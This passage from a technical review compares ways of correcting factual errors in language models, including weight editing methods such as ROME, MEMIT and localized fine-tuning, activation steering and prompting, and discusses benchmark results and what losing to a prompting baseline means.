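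HalluEditBench starts from real errors, but it doesn't show that any method restored recall. In one of its examples, a model names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist instead of Jakub Pachocki. If the model learned from text written before the change, it has nothing to recall, so the edit has to supply the new name.

Some of the other errors are probably recall failures, because the unedited models answered some questions correctly in a different form. Guessing explains part of this on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but much less on the reworded ones. Researchers could select facts that a model gets wrong in one wording and right in several others, then compare few-shot examples and step-by-step reasoning with repairs that don't supply the answer. Jan and colleagues made a loosely similar comparison on two-step questions, and step-by-step reasoning did better than back-patching.

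### Inserting concepts instead of correcting facts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of steering with prompting, tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction. It doesn't test factual repair. The results are still relevant because many repairs use the same kinds of steering, but a method that reliably makes a model mention the bridge may be bad at getting it to recall where the bridge is.

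They used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but an answer rated 0 on any of the three scores 0 overall. This prevents a method from winning by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

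Wu and colleagues tuned steering fairly. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half. The prompting baseline had nothing to tune. Another language model wrote one prompt for each concept, and they put it before the instruction.

They also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models, except for full fine-tuning, which covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

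| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank changes to activations) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
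| Probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting controlled the model's output best, and fine-tuning also beat every steering method on average. Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 was small in one test on the 2-billion-parameter model (0.698 versus 0.633) and much larger in the bigger model. If the gap keeps growing with model size, comparisons on small models will make steering look more competitive than it is in larger ones.

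The probe direction detected concepts about as well as any method but was one of the worst at steering. H-Neurons showed the same gap between detection and control. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examines this gap for factual errors by steering seven models along the directions its probes use to detect those errors. It also compares the probes with the confidence and entropy of the model's output, which are sensible untargeted baselines for detection.

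A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Researchers try to label each feature with a concept. In *AXBENCH*, the labels came from an automated process. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were one reason steering with the features worked badly. They made their own labels by matching each feature's activity to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best-matching features per site and chose a separate steering strength for each.

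With these labels, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AXBENCH*, but not quite as well as prompting. The match with LoRA is uncertain because Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the earlier study, which used LoRA to insert different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have too.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since training prepared the model to follow instructions. That would matter if the goal were to judge how well a feature represents a concept, but for someone who wants to control the model, that training is a good reason to use a prompt.

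Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from how prompts work. They ran a model with and without a steering prompt on the same answer and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation a at each token:

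new activation = a + α · max(0, a · w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are trained numbers that determine where to steer. Their best version applies this steering at every layer and is trained to match the activations that the prompt produces.

It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 1.075. The smaller model's answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Prompting did better on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions. In three of four models, it scored 0.7 to 13.8 points higher than an all-layer version trained to make the desired answers likely. Combining the two worked better than prompting alone in all four.

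This is good evidence that steering can compete with prompting, but it doesn't support a diagnosis, because the method acts on all layers and learns from a prompt that already works. In another of Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, steering strengthened one of the three traits, a tendency to hallucinate, which is the opposite of a repair.

### Why fine-tuning looked weak as an editing method

Early editing papers usually reported that fine-tuning either failed to make a lasting edit or damaged the model's knowledge of other facts. Two later studies traced much of this failure and damage to the training set-up.

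In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained the model to predict only the answer given the prompt, such as "Nintendo" after "TextEdit, a product of". Naive fine-tuning trains on the whole sentence, so much of the training goes into predicting the prompt. They also added 15 variants of each prompt with random text in front, as other editing methods do, and 20 facts that should stay the same. Without such facts, the training doesn't penalize changes to the rest of the model's knowledge.

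One study made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with LoRA and compared the results with MEMIT's. The edit score is the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompts, success on rewordings of those prompts, and performance on other facts.

| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 44.8 | 52.8 |
| Training only on the answer | 58.3 | 54.3 |
| With varied prompts added | 56.1 | 63.7 |
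| With unedited facts added | 62.0 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 |

On CounterFact, where the edits introduce errors, fine-tuning and MEMIT perform almost equally. The unedited facts make the biggest difference there, raising the score by 22.8 points.

On ZsRE, where the edits insert true facts, fine-tuning's 11-point lead over MEMIT is a little misleading. The score for other facts, which is the model's accuracy on unrelated questions, was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 35.6% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably raised it by teaching the model how to answer this kind of question. If fine-tuning had also scored 26.6% on other facts, its overall score would have been about 52, only one point above MEMIT's.

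Fine-tuning was less successful for single edits. In GPT-2 XL, it scored 83.1 on CounterFact, compared with 89.2 for ROME, although it scored higher than ROME on ZsRE, 51.4 to 47.9. After the 10,000 CounterFact edits, the fine-tuned GPT-J wrote very repetitive text. Its variety score fell from 622 to 352, compared with 620 for MEMIT. Training on some Wikipedia text at the same time raised the variety score to 609 and lowered the edit score by only 1.7 points.

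Gangadhar and Stratos also tried training only layers 3 to 5, which are among the layers that MEMIT edits. This raised the CounterFact score from 86.5 to 91.1, so a location chosen by causal tracing may help fine-tuning as well. But they also dropped LoRA, a change that alone had raised the score by 1.5 points in GPT-2 XL. They didn't try other groups of three layers, so the gain could come from training fewer layers rather than these particular ones.

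In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a different problem, with later facts overwriting earlier ones. Researchers who edit models often assume that corrections arrive one at a time, so their code trained on each fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never went back. When Yang and colleagues edited 1,000 facts this way in five groups, the final model was correct on 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first.

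Ordinary fine-tuning goes through all the facts several times. Switching to this approach with FT-M in LLaMA-3-8B raised success on ZsRE from 75.3% to 99.7%, and success on rewordings from 67.2% to 91.8%. With AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, success rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. FT-L stayed at zero because it trains only on the last token of the answer, which may also help explain why it came last in HalluEditBench. Training on several facts at once, instead of updating the weights after each one, then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

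Yang and colleagues also searched for the best place to train LLaMA-3-8B. They tried five parts of each of its 32 layers (the whole layer, the attention block, the MLP and each of two MLP matrices), for a total of 160 locations. Training almost any of them gave near-perfect success on the edited questions. The model handled reworded questions best when early layers were trained, but training later layers best preserved its general abilities. They chose one MLP matrix in layer 22, far from the layers that causal tracing usually indicates.

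They then compared their method, LocFT-BF, with several others on 3,000 edits per dataset. The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B. General ability is the average accuracy on five tests. The unedited model averaged 57.3%.

| Method | ZsRE, edited questions | ZsRE, rewordings | CounterFact, edited questions | CounterFact, rewordings | General ability after ZsRE | Seconds per ZsRE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
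| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 71.9% | 48.5% | 25.7% | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.7% | 12.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.0% | 0.3 |

LocFT-BF beat the next best method on the edited questions by an average of 33.7 points across three models and three datasets. It scored lower than MEMIT and AlphaEdit on the CounterFact rewordings, which put irrelevant text in front of the prompt. Both methods add such text during editing, and LocFT-BF scored higher than they did when it did the same.

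MEMIT's 26.2% on ZsRE is surprisingly low, given that it had reached 96.7% with 10,000 edits in GPT-J. The newer test uses a different model, requires it to generate the complete answer unaided, and lets edits accumulate. If MEMIT's edits must be applied in sequence while fine-tuning can revisit them all, the test favours fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues reply that real corrections rarely arrive strictly one by one, and that retraining on the whole collection takes little compute. That is a reasonable defence of fine-tuning as a practical tool, but the fairest comparison with MEMIT is still the one in which both methods apply all the edits at once, and their results in that comparison were close.

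### What losing to a baseline means

If a prompt outperforms a repair, that is almost no evidence against the diagnosis behind the repair. A prompt can work around a broken step, for instance by stating the fact the model failed to look up, so it can succeed whichever component was at fault. Suppose a good prompt would outperform the repair 80% of the time if the diagnosis were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong. Seeing the prompt do better would then multiply the odds that the diagnosis is right by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

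Prompts can nevertheless help test a diagnosis. If certain heads fail to extract the right answer and few-shot examples correct the error, the examples may work by making those heads active again. Researchers could silence the heads while the examples are in the prompt and compare the result with silencing random heads from the same layers. If the correction disappeared only when the diagnosed heads were silenced, the prompt would have worked through them. If the correction survived their silencing, the prompt probably worked through other components, and the diagnosis would remain untested.

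A repair that corrects fewer answers may be preferable if it requires less computation per query. ITI adds the same vector at every token, so Li, Patel and colleagues could build it permanently into the model with no extra computation per query. If each of the 41 examples in their few-shot prompt takes 40 tokens, the prompt adds about 1,600 tokens to every question, although a system can store and reuse much of the computation for them.

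In-context editing also requires finding the right fact to put in the prompt, which in practice means searching a collection of documents for each question. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested this approach on a large stream of factual updates. Retrieval far outperformed ROME, MEMIT and other specialised editors but needed more computation per query. LoRA fine-tuning also outperformed the editors when computation per query was equal, so needing less computation than retrieval is not an advantage specific to targeted edits.

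Edits to the weights can be more persistent than prompts. Huang and colleagues told models up to ten times that their corrected answers were wrong. Models with the fact in the prompt often abandoned the correction. After ROME or MEMIT edits, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B kept it almost as often after ten rounds as at the start, though Llama2-7B abandoned it with every method. LoRA also changes the weights, but its corrections were not especially persistent. The score counts how often the model answers "yes" when it should keep its answer, so an edit that made a model say "yes" more often would also look persistent. Asking the edited model to confirm some false answers would test for this.

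The evidence is mixed on whether a targeted edit is also narrower than a prompt. Huang and colleagues asked other questions about the same subjects, such as who OpenAI's chief executive is, and checked whether the answers changed. In Llama3-8B, about 60% of answers stayed the same with in-context editing, compared with less than 40% after ROME or MEMIT. A prompt is also easy to leave out when a question is unrelated to the correction.

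For single CounterFact edits, ROME left 75.4% of neighbouring facts intact, compared with 69.0% for fine-tuning. Training can also have few side effects without a mechanistic diagnosis. Yang and colleagues found that training a single matrix preserved general abilities well, while training several layers or the whole model damaged them. They chose that matrix by trying the alternatives.
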